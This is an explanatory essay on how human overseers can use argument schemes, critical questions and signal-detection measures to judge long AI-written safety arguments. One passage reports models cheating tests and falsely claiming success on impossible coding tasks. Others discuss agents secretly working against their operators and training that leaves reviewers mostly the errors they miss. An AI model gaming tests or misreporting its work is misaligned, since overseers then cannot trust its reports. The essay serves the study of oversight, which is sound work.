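# Critical questions and structured techniques as aids to judging AI arguments

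## Why people judge arguments by intuition, and why that matters for overseeing AI

Critical questions and structured analytic techniques are written aids for judging reasoning. Critical questions come from argumentation theory, the study of how people argue outside formal logic. Each question checks for one way that a common pattern of reasoning, called an argument scheme, can fail. Argument from expert opinion is one such scheme. Structured analytic techniques come from intelligence work, where agencies teach analysts to write down their evidence and assumptions before reaching a conclusion. The best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, puts the evidence and the rival explanations in a table. Both kinds of aid predate today's AI systems, but they are relevant to AI because models now write long arguments that somebody, here called an overseer or reviewer, has to accept or reject.

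Suppose a company wants to release a new AI agent, and an earlier model has written a forty-page argument that the agent is safe. The argument covers thirty tests of honesty, offers innocent explanations for two bad results, and concludes that the agent is very unlikely to work secretly against the people who run it. It is clearly written and sounds confident. The reviewer knows the field fairly well and has two days to decide whether to sign off. She can rerun a few of the tests, but the conclusion depends on whether honesty in thirty artificial settings reveals much about conduct in real ones, which is harder to check. In practice, she may decide based on her general impression of the document.

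Heuristic judgment means judging an argument by easy cues, such as its length, fluency, confident tone or agreement with the reader's beliefs, instead of by its reasons. The idea developed in research on persuasion. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students a message with either two or six arguments, from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and likeability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were instead persuaded more by the likeable communicator.

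Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, argue more generally that people fall back on cues when they lack the motivation or the ability to weigh the arguments. They compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the material and relates each answer to it, while the other doesn't and relies on rules of thumb, such as "a" seldom being the right answer. The second student may be thinking hard, but only about exams in general and hardly at all about the subject. The safety reviewer could easily end up in the same position. Urging her to concentrate would not help much, because she already has every motive to get the answer right but may lack the knowledge to test the central step.

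### The main cues

There is good experimental evidence that an argument's agreement with people's prior beliefs affects how they judge it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, asked 54 University of Michigan undergraduates to rate 14 short arguments on seven issues, including the death penalty, abortion and hitting children. They had recorded the students' opinions four to six weeks earlier. Each argument had one premise and a conclusion, for example that the state should abolish the death penalty because it may send innocent people to their deaths. Edwards and Smith told the students to rate how far the conclusion followed from the premise, regardless of whether they thought the conclusion was true.

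On five of the seven issues, students with strong opinions rated the argument against their own side about half as strong as the argument for it, and took longer to read the opposing argument. When the students later listed their thoughts on each issue, those who had read a conclusion they disagreed with wrote mostly refutations. On the other two issues, blood-alcohol checks and death sentences for minors, neither ratings nor reading times differed significantly.

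The reading times show that the students worked harder on the arguments they disliked, and they used the extra effort to refute them, while they scrutinised the congenial ones less. A procedure that simply makes reviewers work harder could therefore do little where a reviewer already agrees with the conclusion, as someone who has spent a year building the new agent probably would. Part of the effect may be defensible, since a person with good grounds for thinking a conclusion false has some reason to suspect a flaw in any argument for it. But the students only had to say whether the conclusion followed, which does not depend on whether it is true. Knowledge does not seem to prevent the bias either. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found that readers argued against contrary political arguments and accepted supporting ones uncritically, and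 that the resulting polarisation was greatest among people with the strongest prior views and the most political sophistication.

An argument's length seems to sway mainly readers who know little about the topic or have little stake in it. In an experiment Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984, students read a case for a compulsory comprehensive exam at their university. *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) recounts how the experiment compared three strong arguments with nine specious ones. One of the specious arguments likened giving the exam only to graduate students to racial discrimination. Students who thought the exam would start the following year found the three strong arguments more persuasive, while those who thought it was ten years off were more persuaded by the nine specious ones.

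That result needs some caution because a 1987 follow-up, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, found no significant main effect on any measure. It again compared nine arguments with three, this time with arguments of moderate quality, and raised involvement by letting students vote on their own final exam questions. Extra reasons can even make a case less persuasive. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either an official list of ten reasons to quit or only its two strongest reasons, and those who saw two reported a greater inclination to quit (5.36 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale). In their later study on exercise, the shorter list had this advantage only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Careful readers apparently average the strength of the reasons they read, so a weak reason lowers the average.

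*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) came closer to isolating the effect of length. The researchers gave 120 students an interview in which a biology student made three arguments against environmental preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the researchers wrote each one in a version of about 160 words and another about half as long, with essentially the same content. Beforehand, every student had listed the facts they knew about preservation and the times they had acted on the issue. Those who listed fewer than four items moved further towards the speaker's view after the long version than after the short one. The best-informed third barely responded to length, and strong arguments moved them more than weak ones. The planned comparisons supported both findings, but the overall interaction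 between length and knowledge was not statistically significant, so the evidence that the groups differed is weaker than the evidence that length swayed the uninformed students.

In the same study, after giving their opinions, all the students rated how strong, well thought out and convincing the message was. The uninformed third rated the strong messages well above the weak ones, much as the others did. But the strong messages had not changed their opinions more than the weak ones. If anything, the weak messages had moved them slightly more, though not significantly. So these readers could see the difference in quality when asked about it, but had not used it when forming their opinions. This is one small experiment with arguments chosen to differ plainly, but it gives some reason to hope that a well-placed question can help.

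The evidence here on fluency and confident tone is thinner. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that a source's expertise swayed readers when the issue mattered little to them, while argument quality swayed them when it mattered a lot. An assured style may work partly by suggesting expertise. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists tone, confidence and crispness as surface features that non-experts can use to judge how far to trust an expert. It asks whether similar signals exist for AI models but reports no experiment.

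Each of these cues has some basis. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate length with strength because, in their experience, compelling cases tend to be longer and more detailed. A person who writes forty clear pages has usually spent weeks on them and understands the subject. A language model can write forty clear pages for a bad argument about as easily as for a good one, so length becomes a much less useful cue.

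### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein investigated where good snap judgments come from. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had spent his studying experts who get things right, so they expected to disagree. Klein's evidence included fire commanders who typically thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and then did it. It also included nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, at first without being able to explain how. Kahneman's evidence included his own experience assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. After each interview he felt that he knew the candidate, and he kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive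 value. He called this the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that the reliability of an intuition depends on whether the environment is regular enough to be predictable and whether the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities. Learning them requires feedback, which Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say must be immediate and accurate. A person's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable guide to whether it is right.

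Overseers meet these conditions for some of their work. Someone who approves a model's bug fixes learns within minutes whether the tests pass, and after several hundred fixes may have good intuition for which ones are bad. The reviewer of the safety argument is much worse off. If she rejects it, the company may never release the agent, and nobody finds out whether she was right. If she approves it and nothing goes wrong, she learns little, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. She would learn most from a disaster. Her work may also lack regularity, since a new model that behaves differently replaces the old one every few months. A reviewer may therefore read a hundred such arguments and become more confident without becoming more skilled.

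### Tasks that are hard to supervise

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, examines the plan to have AI agents do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, but people can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can recognize a picture of a bus even though nobody can specify exactly what makes it one. The paper defines a task as hard to supervise when it is fuzzy and human judgment of the results is also systematically flawed.

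Safety arguments depend on such tasks because researchers cannot put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm just to see what happens. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of small models trained to misbehave, and then judge how far the results carry over. Physicists have made many bad judgments of this sort and recovered because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on the same correction, because the first clear sign of an over-optimistic assessment may be the release of a dangerous system.

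Training makes this problem worse. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so the kinds of output people rate highly become more common. When reviewers notice an error, they rate the output lower, and training discourages errors of that type. But an output with an error they miss earns the same reward as a correct one. As a result, errors become rarer overall, and a larger share of those that remain are ones reviewers do not notice.

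In an invented example of how strong this effect could be, reviewers check 100 faulty arguments. Eighty have an obvious kind of fault, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 have a subtle kind, which they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch 74 and miss 26, of which 8 have the obvious kind of fault and 18 the subtle kind. If training shifts the model's mistakes towards the mixture that got through, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, will catch only about 35% of the faults in the next batch and about 14% after another round. Real training adjusts a model gradually and does not filter its outputs so neatly, but the shift is in the same direction.

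Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why human review may fail. Agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that people are tempted to skim it, and some future arguments may rest on concepts that humans cannot follow at all. The paper did not test reviewers, so the size of the problem remains unmeasured. It does cite developers' own reports from spring 2026 that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues add that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry about harder tasks.

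Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. AISI describes the idea as reducing a hard problem to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. A second model may help the human rater, or two models may debate an answer while a human judges. Other schemes break a large question into parts for people to check separately. Bowkis and colleagues think this approach is promising but has gaps, because some of the parts will still require fuzzy judgment and nobody has a satisfactory way to recombine judgments that share hidden assumptions. They are less optimistic about improving the human judge directly, through training, better interfaces or structured deliberation, and think this will probably not be enough. Critical questions and structured techniques mostly belong to this second group. They could still be worth using if they improve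 reviewers' judgments, even if they fall well short of a full solution.

### How to tell whether an aid works

A checklist that leads reviewers to reject more bad arguments looks like a success. It may only have made them readier to reject everything. To separate the two effects, researchers can borrow a measure from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology that deals with telling signals from noise. Let a hit be the rejection of an unsound argument and a false alarm the rejection of a sound one. Then

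d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The picture behind the formula is that every argument gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Unsound arguments give a stronger impression on average, the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a certain level. That level is the rejection threshold. The distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread, is d', and it measures discrimination, or how well the reviewer tells sound from unsound whatever the threshold. A d' of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The formula assumes that both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, which is a convenient approximation.

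Suppose a reviewer rejects 50% of unsound arguments and 20% of sound ones without help, and 70% and 37.5% with a checklist. For comparison, the last row of the table shows an aid that also raises the rejection of unsound arguments to 70% but leaves the rejection of sound ones at 20%.

| Reviewer | Unsound rejected | Sound rejected | z(hit) | z(false alarm) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50% | 20% | 0.000 | −0.842 | 0.84 |
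| With the checklist | 70% | 37.5% | 0.524 | −0.319 | 0.84 |
| With a better aid | 70% | 20% | 0.524 | −0.842 | 1.37 |

The checklist has made reviewers more sceptical but no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. A manager could have achieved the same result by telling them to be tougher. That might be sensible, since releasing a dangerous agent is far worse than delaying a harmless one, but reviewers now reject nearly twice as many sound arguments and understand the arguments they review no better than before.

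Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, can hide all this because it depends on how many of the arguments are unsound. If half are unsound, the checklist raises accuracy from 65% to about 66%. If nine in ten are unsound, accuracy rises from 53% to 69%, but if only one in ten is, it falls from 77% to 63%. Real reviewing may be closer to that last case, since AISI expects that nearly all the material people see when auditing AI work will by default be fine. A trial that contains only flawed arguments cannot measure false alarms, so it cannot show whether an aid improved anyone's judgment.

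Computing d' also requires knowing which arguments are sound, and nobody knows whether the forty-page safety argument is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes that experiments could use. The first is questions that experts can settle, which are given to non-experts to review. The second is research problems that people have already solved, but too recently for the solutions to be in the model's training data.

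## How argument schemes and their critical questions work

Most of the reasoning in a safety argument is defeasible, which means that new information can remove the premises' support for the conclusion without showing any premise to be false. Suppose a patient concludes that his rash is harmless because a doctor said so. That is reasonable until he learns that she was looking at a photograph of someone else's arm. It is still true that she is a doctor and that she said the rash was harmless, but this no longer gives him any reason to think that his is. Deductive reasoning cannot fail in this way. If all the agent's logs are in English and this file is one of its logs, then the file is in English, whatever else anyone finds out.

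Most argument schemes are patterns of defeasible reasoning, with blanks for the particulars. Aristotle collected such patterns and called them topics, and since the 1960s scholars have attached critical questions to them. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, built the best-known collection. In *Visualization tools, argumentation schemes and expert opinion evidence in law*, Walton (2007) explains that the schemes were originally meant to teach university students critical thinking for tasks such as writing essays. In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, Lumer (2022) counts 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes in the standard edition, which Walton published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008.

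### Argument from expert opinion

Writers on the subject often use this scheme as their example. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

- Major premise: Source E is an expert in subject domain D, which contains proposition A.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: Plausibly, A is true.

An argument from expert opinion relies on the generalisation that what experts claim within their own field is generally true. Walton's six critical questions cover the argument's premises and the usual exceptions to this generalisation. For example, the forty-page safety argument might quote a professor of computer security who says that the agent could not have distinguished its tests from real use.

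| Critical question | What the reviewer would find out about the professor |
|---|---|
| Expertise: How credible is E as an expert source? | Her qualifications, her record and what other specialists think of her |
| Field: Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Whether knowing about computer security helps in judging what a language model can infer from a prompt |
| Opinion: What did E assert that implies A? | Her exact words, which may be only that she saw no obvious giveaway in the ten tests she read |
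| Trustworthiness: Is E personally reliable as a source? | Whether she is honest and careful, and whether the company pays her |
| Consistency: Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Whether researchers who study how models recognise tests agree with her |
| Backup evidence: Is E's assertion based on evidence? | Whether she examined the tests or gave an offhand opinion |

A reader who relies on the professor's title has only begun to answer the expertise question and hasn't considered the other five. When an expert is paid, checking for lies isn't enough. Parties to American trials generally pay their own experts, and Walton notes that outright mouthpieces may be fairly rare there, but that selective evidence and slightly shaded testimony are a subtler problem. An honest professor on the company's payroll could also select evidence or shade testimony without noticing.

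### Two more schemes

In an argument from cause to effect, the arguer claims that A generally causes B and that A has occurred, and concludes that B will occur. Developers might argue in a safety report that training on honest answers generally makes models more honest, that they trained their agent on such answers, and that the agent will therefore be more honest. The reviewer should ask how strong the causal generalisation is and how good the evidence for it is. *A Network of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Pyon and Ri, 2022) also quotes the interfering factor question, which asks whether other causes could prevent the effect in this case. A later stage of training that rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any means would be such a cause.

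An argument from example draws a general claim from one or more cases, such as "the agent told the truth in these thirty tests, so it generally tells the truth." Becker's *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions* cites the first question from Walton's collection, which is whether the claim about the example is true. The reviewer should then ask whether the example is typical of the cases the general claim covers, and whether anything special about it limits what it shows. The developers wrote all thirty tests, so the reviewer should probably spend the most time on whether the tests are typical.

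### Working through a short argument

To use a scheme, a reviewer identifies the pattern of the argument, fills in the blanks, asks each critical question, and decides what a question without a good answer does to the conclusion. Here is an invented paragraph of the sort a model might write about its successor:

> The new model solved 81% of the 500 multi-step word problems in a benchmark, while the old model solved 62%. A model that reasons better will solve more such problems. The gain therefore shows that the new model reasons better.

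This fits the scheme of argument from evidence to a hypothesis, which Hahn and Hornikx (2015) discuss in *A normative framework for argument quality*. In this scheme, if hypothesis A is true, people will observe B; they have observed B; therefore A is true. Here A is "the new model reasons better" and B is "the new model scores higher". The scheme has three critical questions.

One critical question is whether A would lead to B. It very likely would, because the old model failed 38% of the problems, which left a better reasoner plenty of room to improve. Another is whether anyone has observed B. The reviewer checks that both models had the same instructions, time and marking. They did, and with 500 problems a gap of 19 points is far too large to be chance.

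Could B be true for some reason other than A? She looks up the dates. The benchmark's problems and answers appeared online after the developers collected the old model's training data but before they collected the new model's, so the new model may have memorised answers. She asks for a rerun on 200 fresh problems of the same kind and difficulty. The new model solves 64% of them and the old one 62%, a difference well within chance.

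Every number in the paragraph was correct, and so was its general statement about better reasoners, so a careful reader checking each sentence for errors could have passed it. Hahn and Hornikx point out that, taken as deductive logic, the pattern is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, so the argument's strength depends on the answer to the question about other reasons.

Often, nobody will be able to arrange a rerun, and nobody will know whether the problems were in the training data. Argumentation theorists disagree about whether the reviewer should then suspend the conclusion until she gets an answer, keep it until somebody demonstrates a leak, or keep it with less confidence.

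### What a question attacks

Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, base the questions on three conditions for a good argument. Its premises must be acceptable, be relevant to the conclusion, and give sufficient reason to accept it. In the expert scheme, the field question challenges the major premise and the opinion question challenges the minor one. Questions about expertise, trustworthiness and backup evidence challenge the inference from the premises to the conclusion. The consistency question can also challenge the conclusion itself, because disagreement among experts is a reason to doubt this expert and may be a reason to think her claim false.

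The philosopher John Pollock called a reason to think a conclusion false a rebutting defeater, and a reason to doubt the inference to that conclusion an undercutting defeater. He illustrated the difference with an object that looks red. If an observer learns that a red lamp is shining on the object, she has an undercutting defeater, because its appearance is no longer a reason to think it red. But she has no reason to think it is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light.

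The leaked benchmark problems are an undercutting defeater, because a model that has memorised the answers might still reason better than its predecessor. The rerun comes closer to a rebuttal, since a much better reasoner should have done better on the fresh problems too. A reviewer could easily confuse the two and reject a claim when she has only lost one piece of evidence for it. If the agent could recognise all thirty honesty tests, for instance, they would show little about its honesty, but it could still be honest.

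### Who has to bring the evidence

On the traditional view, asking an appropriate critical question temporarily defeats an argument. The burden of proof, the obligation to supply evidence, returns to the arguer, and the conclusion is suspended until the arguer gives a satisfactory answer. The philosopher Robert Pinto objected that asking a question is not enough to do this. In his view, critical questions point to places where a critic might find evidence against the argument, but the critic still has to find it.

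Godden and Walton accept part of this. They distinguish a weak way of asking, which only probes, from a strong way, which implies a claim. If the reviewer asks in the weak sense whether anything else could explain the benchmark gain, the arguer must reply, but "nothing that we know of" may be enough. The argument then stands again until the reviewer shows that the reply is inadequate. If she asks in the strong sense, implying that something else does explain the gain, she must support that claim.

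In a different proposal, the burden depends on the question. Walton argues that anyone who asks the trustworthiness or consistency question needs evidence, because a suggestion of bias or disagreement has no weight without it. The arguer must respond to the other four as soon as someone asks them. Carneades, a computer model of argument that Hahn and Hornikx describe, treats the same two questions as exceptions for the critic to establish. Its designers argue that a critic can produce an instance of unreliable behaviour more easily than an arguer can prove there are none. More generally, they want the burden to fall on whoever has better access to the evidence.

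This last principle seems the most useful one for overseers, and it often favours the reviewer. The developer can search the training data for a leak and the reviewer usually can't, so the burden of proof falls on the developer, even though a leak looks like an exception for the reviewer to prove. The rule that a brief answer restores the argument suits conversations between people better than reviews of model output. A model can produce a fluent reply as easily as a fluent report, so a reviewer who accepted such replies by default would gain little from asking questions.

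The traditional rule has the opposite defect. If asking a critical question is enough to suspend an argument, a reviewer can suspend every argument she reads, sound or not, by reciting the list of questions. That changes her threshold for rejecting arguments but doesn't make her better at telling sound ones from unsound ones.

A reviewer reading alone also has nobody to shift a burden of proof to. Hahn and Hornikx doubt that this legal notion belongs in questions of truth at all, since a consideration that bears on the truth matters whoever raises it. Burdens of proof make more sense as rules for decisions, where they can reflect how harmful a mistake would be. *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) recounts Pinto's example of a gold ring. The usual signs of gold may satisfy a customer buying the ring, but a court deciding an insurance claim on it would want an expert.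 Becker writes more generally that the reliability of a conclusion has to match the risk of acting on it wrongly. On that basis, a reviewer could reasonably insist that the developer rule out a leak if the argument is for a release, but let the matter go in an internal progress report.

### Whether a list can be complete

According to Godden and Walton, an argument must meet the condition set by each critical question that someone raises, but it can meet all of these conditions and still be flawed, because the questions cover only the typical failures. Godden and Walton add that an evaluation of a defeasible argument can be complete only relative to the information available at the time.

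Adding more questions does not obviously help. Walton and his co-authors later divided the six questions on expert opinion into 21 sub-questions, covering matters such as the expert's employer, publications and honesty. Hahn and Hornikx remark that one could also ask whether somebody had drugged the expert. A reviewer loses little by ignoring such a remote possibility, but the lists also omit ordinary problems.

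One such omission is in the scheme for popular opinion, in which the arguer infers that a claim is true because nearly everyone in some group accepts it. Its critical questions are whether a large majority accepts the claim, whether there is other evidence against it, and what reason there is to think the majority is right. Hahn and Hornikx compare these questions with a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If group members judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy rises with the size of the group. When members copy one another or share sources, much of this advantage can disappear. Hahn and Hornikx consider this lack of independence the main limit on the accuracy of groups, and none of the three questions covers it.

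Suppose an AI reports that most of the five AI reviewers that checked its work approved it. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. A human reviewer who asks why the majority should be right might think of shared mistakes, but only if she already knows to look for them.

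*Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* finds that many of the schemes in Walton's 1996 and 2006 books lack a question prompting the reader to look for new information, even though new information can defeat any defeasible argument.

A list of critical questions can be complete if it is very general: Are the premises true? Do they support the conclusion? Is there some other reason to think the conclusion false? Any flaw in an argument should fall under one of these. But asking whether the benchmark scores support the conclusion doesn't prompt a reviewer to check when the problems went online, whereas the specific question about other reasons for the result does. Specific lists are useful because they name particular failures, but for the same reason they will miss others, so finishing one is not by itself a reason to accept an argument.

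### Whether the schemes track truth

Lumer has a more basic objection, which is to Walton's method. Walton collected patterns of argument that people commonly use, analysed them and turned them into standards. Lumer thinks a theory of argument should start from the purpose of arguments, which he takes to be reaching and communicating justified beliefs. On this view, a good argument must guarantee that its conclusion is true, close to the truth or probably true. It therefore needs true premises that imply the conclusion by deduction, by probability or in some similar way. Lumer assesses whether the schemes are effective, complete, efficient and properly justified, and finds, among other weaknesses, that they are neither effective nor truly justified.

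An example from Hahn and Hornikx supports him, at least about schemes without their questions. In an argument from sign, the arguer says that B is generally true when A is true and that A is true, then concludes that B is true. The argument "The sun will rise tomorrow, because cheese contains milk" fits this scheme perfectly, since the sun rises regardless of what cheese contains.

A more realistic version could easily appear in a safety report. It may be true that agents that pass a certain honesty test generally behave honestly in use, but only because nearly all agents do, including those that fail the test. Passing would then be no evidence that an agent is honest. A reader would discover this by asking the critical question about how strongly the sign correlates with what it is supposed to indicate, but not by applying the scheme alone.

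Godden and Walton defend the schemes against a related objection from Pinto, that some arguments fit a scheme but give no support to their conclusions. They reply that deductively valid forms also have bad instances, with false or circular premises, yet people still treat validity as a standard. This reply seems only half successful, because a valid form guarantees that true premises yield a true conclusion, while a scheme offers only that they normally do. Collecting arguments that people often make cannot show how often those arguments are right. Lumer's criticism is therefore a strong reason not to treat fitting a scheme as proof that an argument is sound, but a much weaker reason not to use the critical questions as reminders of what to check.

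### Which scheme applies

Pinto also doubted that schemes help anyone work out what an argument is, because a reader has to fill in its unstated premises before seeing which scheme it fits. Godden and Walton partly agree and recommend treating the choice of scheme as a hypothesis to check against the text. *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* warns that with a short list of schemes, some arguments will fit none of them, while a long list increases the risk of misclassification. Becker thinks 60 schemes are too many and three too few.

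The effect of misclassifying the benchmark paragraph depends on which scheme the reviewer chooses. A reviewer who took it for an argument from sign would do fine, because that scheme also has a question about what else might account for the sign. One who took it for an argument from example would ask whether word problems are typical of reasoning in general. That question points to a real weakness, but she might never discover the leak. If the paragraph had opened with "Our evaluation team reports", she might have chosen expert opinion, confirmed that the team was competent and honest, and accepted the conclusion.

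It helps somewhat that many of the questions do not depend on the scheme. Verheij (2002), in *Dialectical Argumentation with Argumentation Schemes*, gives critical questions four roles: they can challenge a premise, point to an exception, state a condition for using the scheme, or point to other arguments about the same conclusion. Verheij notes that readers can challenge premises and look for other arguments whatever the scheme. Becker would likewise move general rules, such as clarifying vague terms and checking sources, out of the individual lists. Hernández (2023), in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, goes further and argues that tying questions to schemes has harmed research on the schemes. It probably makes sense for a reviewer to ask a few general questions about every argument and to learn the specific ones for the few schemes she meets most often.

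### Questions as changes in probability

Hahn and Hornikx want to keep the schemes but put probability theory underneath them. In their account, an argument is evidence for a hypothesis, and its strength depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. In the form of odds, Bayes' theorem says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

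The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. When it is 1, the evidence gives us no reason to change our belief, as with the cheese and the sunrise. The questions about an expert mostly bear on this ratio, because an ignorant or dishonest person may say the same thing whether or not it is true.

They illustrate a rival explanation with a wet lawn. They set the chance of rain at 10%, and seeing the wet lawn raises it to 49%. Learning that the sprinkler is on lowers it to 11%, because the sprinkler explains the wet lawn, which is therefore no longer much evidence of rain.

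The benchmark argument works in the same way. Suppose that, before seeing the scores, the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the new model reasons much better. The table shows what she should believe after seeing the gain, depending on what she thinks about a leak. The probabilities are invented, on the assumption that a leak is equally likely whether or not the model reasons much better.

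| Reviewer's view of a leak before seeing the scores | Chance of such a gain if the model reasons much better | Chance of such a gain if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it reasons much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 89% |
| 40% chance of a leak | 84% | 36% | 2.3 | 70% |
| Certain leak | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |

In the middle row, the question is unanswered, and the reviewer becomes less confident in the conclusion without suspending it. This also gives a sensible answer to the dispute over burden of proof. If she had never thought of a leak, just asking the question should lower her confidence from 89% to about 70%, because she had wrongly left out that possibility. If she had already allowed for a leak, asking again should not change her confidence, and only evidence will help.

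Probabilities also let reviewers combine partial answers. Carneades classifies a statement as acceptable or not, whereas in a Bayesian treatment several weak considerations can together outweigh a strong one. One objection is that nobody knows the right numbers. Hahn and Hornikx reply that only the ratios matter, that people may find ratios easier to judge than absolute values, and that reviewers can vary the numbers to see which ones the conclusion depends on. They cite Kadane and Schum's reconstruction of the evidence in the Sacco and Vanzetti murder trial as a precedent.

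But the reviewer can't learn from the theorem that a leak is possible. She needs the critical question or her own experience for that, which is why Hahn and Hornikx argue for combining the two approaches. Her wishes may also influence her numbers. If she is keen to announce a better model, she can put the chance of a leak at 5% and get 86%, though a colleague can then ask her where the 5% came from.

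## What studies of critical questions have found

A list of critical questions can help only readers who would not otherwise ask them. A group of researchers in the Netherlands has studied which questions people ask without a list. Most of the other evidence comes from American schools and universities, where researchers taught students the questions and then examined their writing.

### What people ask without a list

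Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017), in *Laypeople’s Evaluation of Arguments*, interviewed 108 people with no training in argumentation, most of them visitors to a public library. Each person worked with one argument scheme. They imagined applying for a job as a government minister's speechwriter, for which they had to show that they could tell strong arguments from weak ones. They made up a strong and a weak argument for one claim, ranked five to seven ready-made arguments for another, and explained their choices. The table lists some of the criteria that the researchers found in these explanations and how many people used each one.

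| Scheme | Criteria that most people used | Criteria that fewer people used |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion (24 people) | Expertise (24), trustworthiness (22), careful wording (16) | Internal consistency (5), external consistency (2) |
| Analogy (21) | Relevant similarities (20), differences (19) | Whether the statements were acceptable (8) |
| Example (20) | Relevance (17), causal link within the example (17) | Number of examples (9), typicality (3) |
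| Cause to effect (20) | Whether the cause was sufficient (19) | Relevance (7) |
| Good consequences (22) | Desirability of the effect (22), effectiveness (20) | Efficiency (7), costs or disadvantages (6) |

Much of this matches the schemes' critical questions. One participant dismissed an argument that three famous footballers favoured nuclear energy, because they are known for football. Thirteen of the 24 people judging experts also considered whether an opinion was out of date, for example when they read a remark on nuclear power that Robert Oppenheimer had made in the early 1950s. This is a sensible question, but it is not among Walton's six.

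The criteria that participants rarely used are more worrying for overseers. Only two people judging experts mentioned external consistency, the label closest to asking whether other experts agree. Only three of the 20 people judging examples asked whether an example was typical. Schellens and colleagues suggest that people seemed to check relevance instead, as when a participant rejected a psychology graduate as evidence of what science degrees pay. But relevance is an easier standard to meet. All thirty honesty tests in the forty-page safety argument are relevant to honesty, yet they could still be untypical of real use. Nine people considered the number of examples, and an argument with three examples often did better than an argument with one, so the number of tests alone might reassure readers like these.

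Many participants also had trouble with the idea of a weak argument. Only six of the 20 people who worked on cause-and-effect arguments came up with both a strong and a weak one. When they tried to write a weak argument for a measure, they often wrote an argument against it. This resembles mistaking an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one.

These participants knew they were being tested on telling strong arguments from weak ones, and an interviewer asked them for reasons. The interviews therefore show which criteria people can produce when pressed, but people may use fewer when reading alone. Schellens and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Bart Garssen in which high-school pupils wrote critical comments on arguments. About 32% of the comments on analogies were specific to the scheme, compared with 11% for causal arguments and 6% for the family of schemes that includes expert opinion and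 example.

People can sometimes sense a fault without being able to name it. Frans van Eemeren and his colleagues ran more than twenty experiments, published together in 2009, in which people read short conversations containing either a fallacy or a reasonable version of the same move. Participants almost always rated the fallacy as less reasonable. But when the researchers asked pupils aged 15 to 17 to write down why, a great many gave no answer.

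Two further Dutch experiments measured how far people accepted claims, without asking them to explain why. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012) gave 235 untrained people 30 claims that a consequence was desirable, each with an argument from analogy, authority or consequences. The researchers altered some arguments to violate one of their scheme's criteria. Participants were sensitive to most of these violations. In *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences*, Schellens, Hoeken and Šorm (2014) did the same with 196 people and 30 claims that an action would have a certain outcome. Violations lowered acceptance for seven of the nine criteria.

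So untrained readers already have some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, at least when each argument is short and has a single fault. A list of questions therefore has less to add, although it could still remind people of criteria they tend to neglect. According to earlier findings cited in the 2014 study, people respond more to how desirable a consequence is than to how likely it is. A safety reviewer needs to focus on likelihood instead, because everyone agrees that an honest agent would be desirable and the dispute is about whether this agent is likely to be honest.

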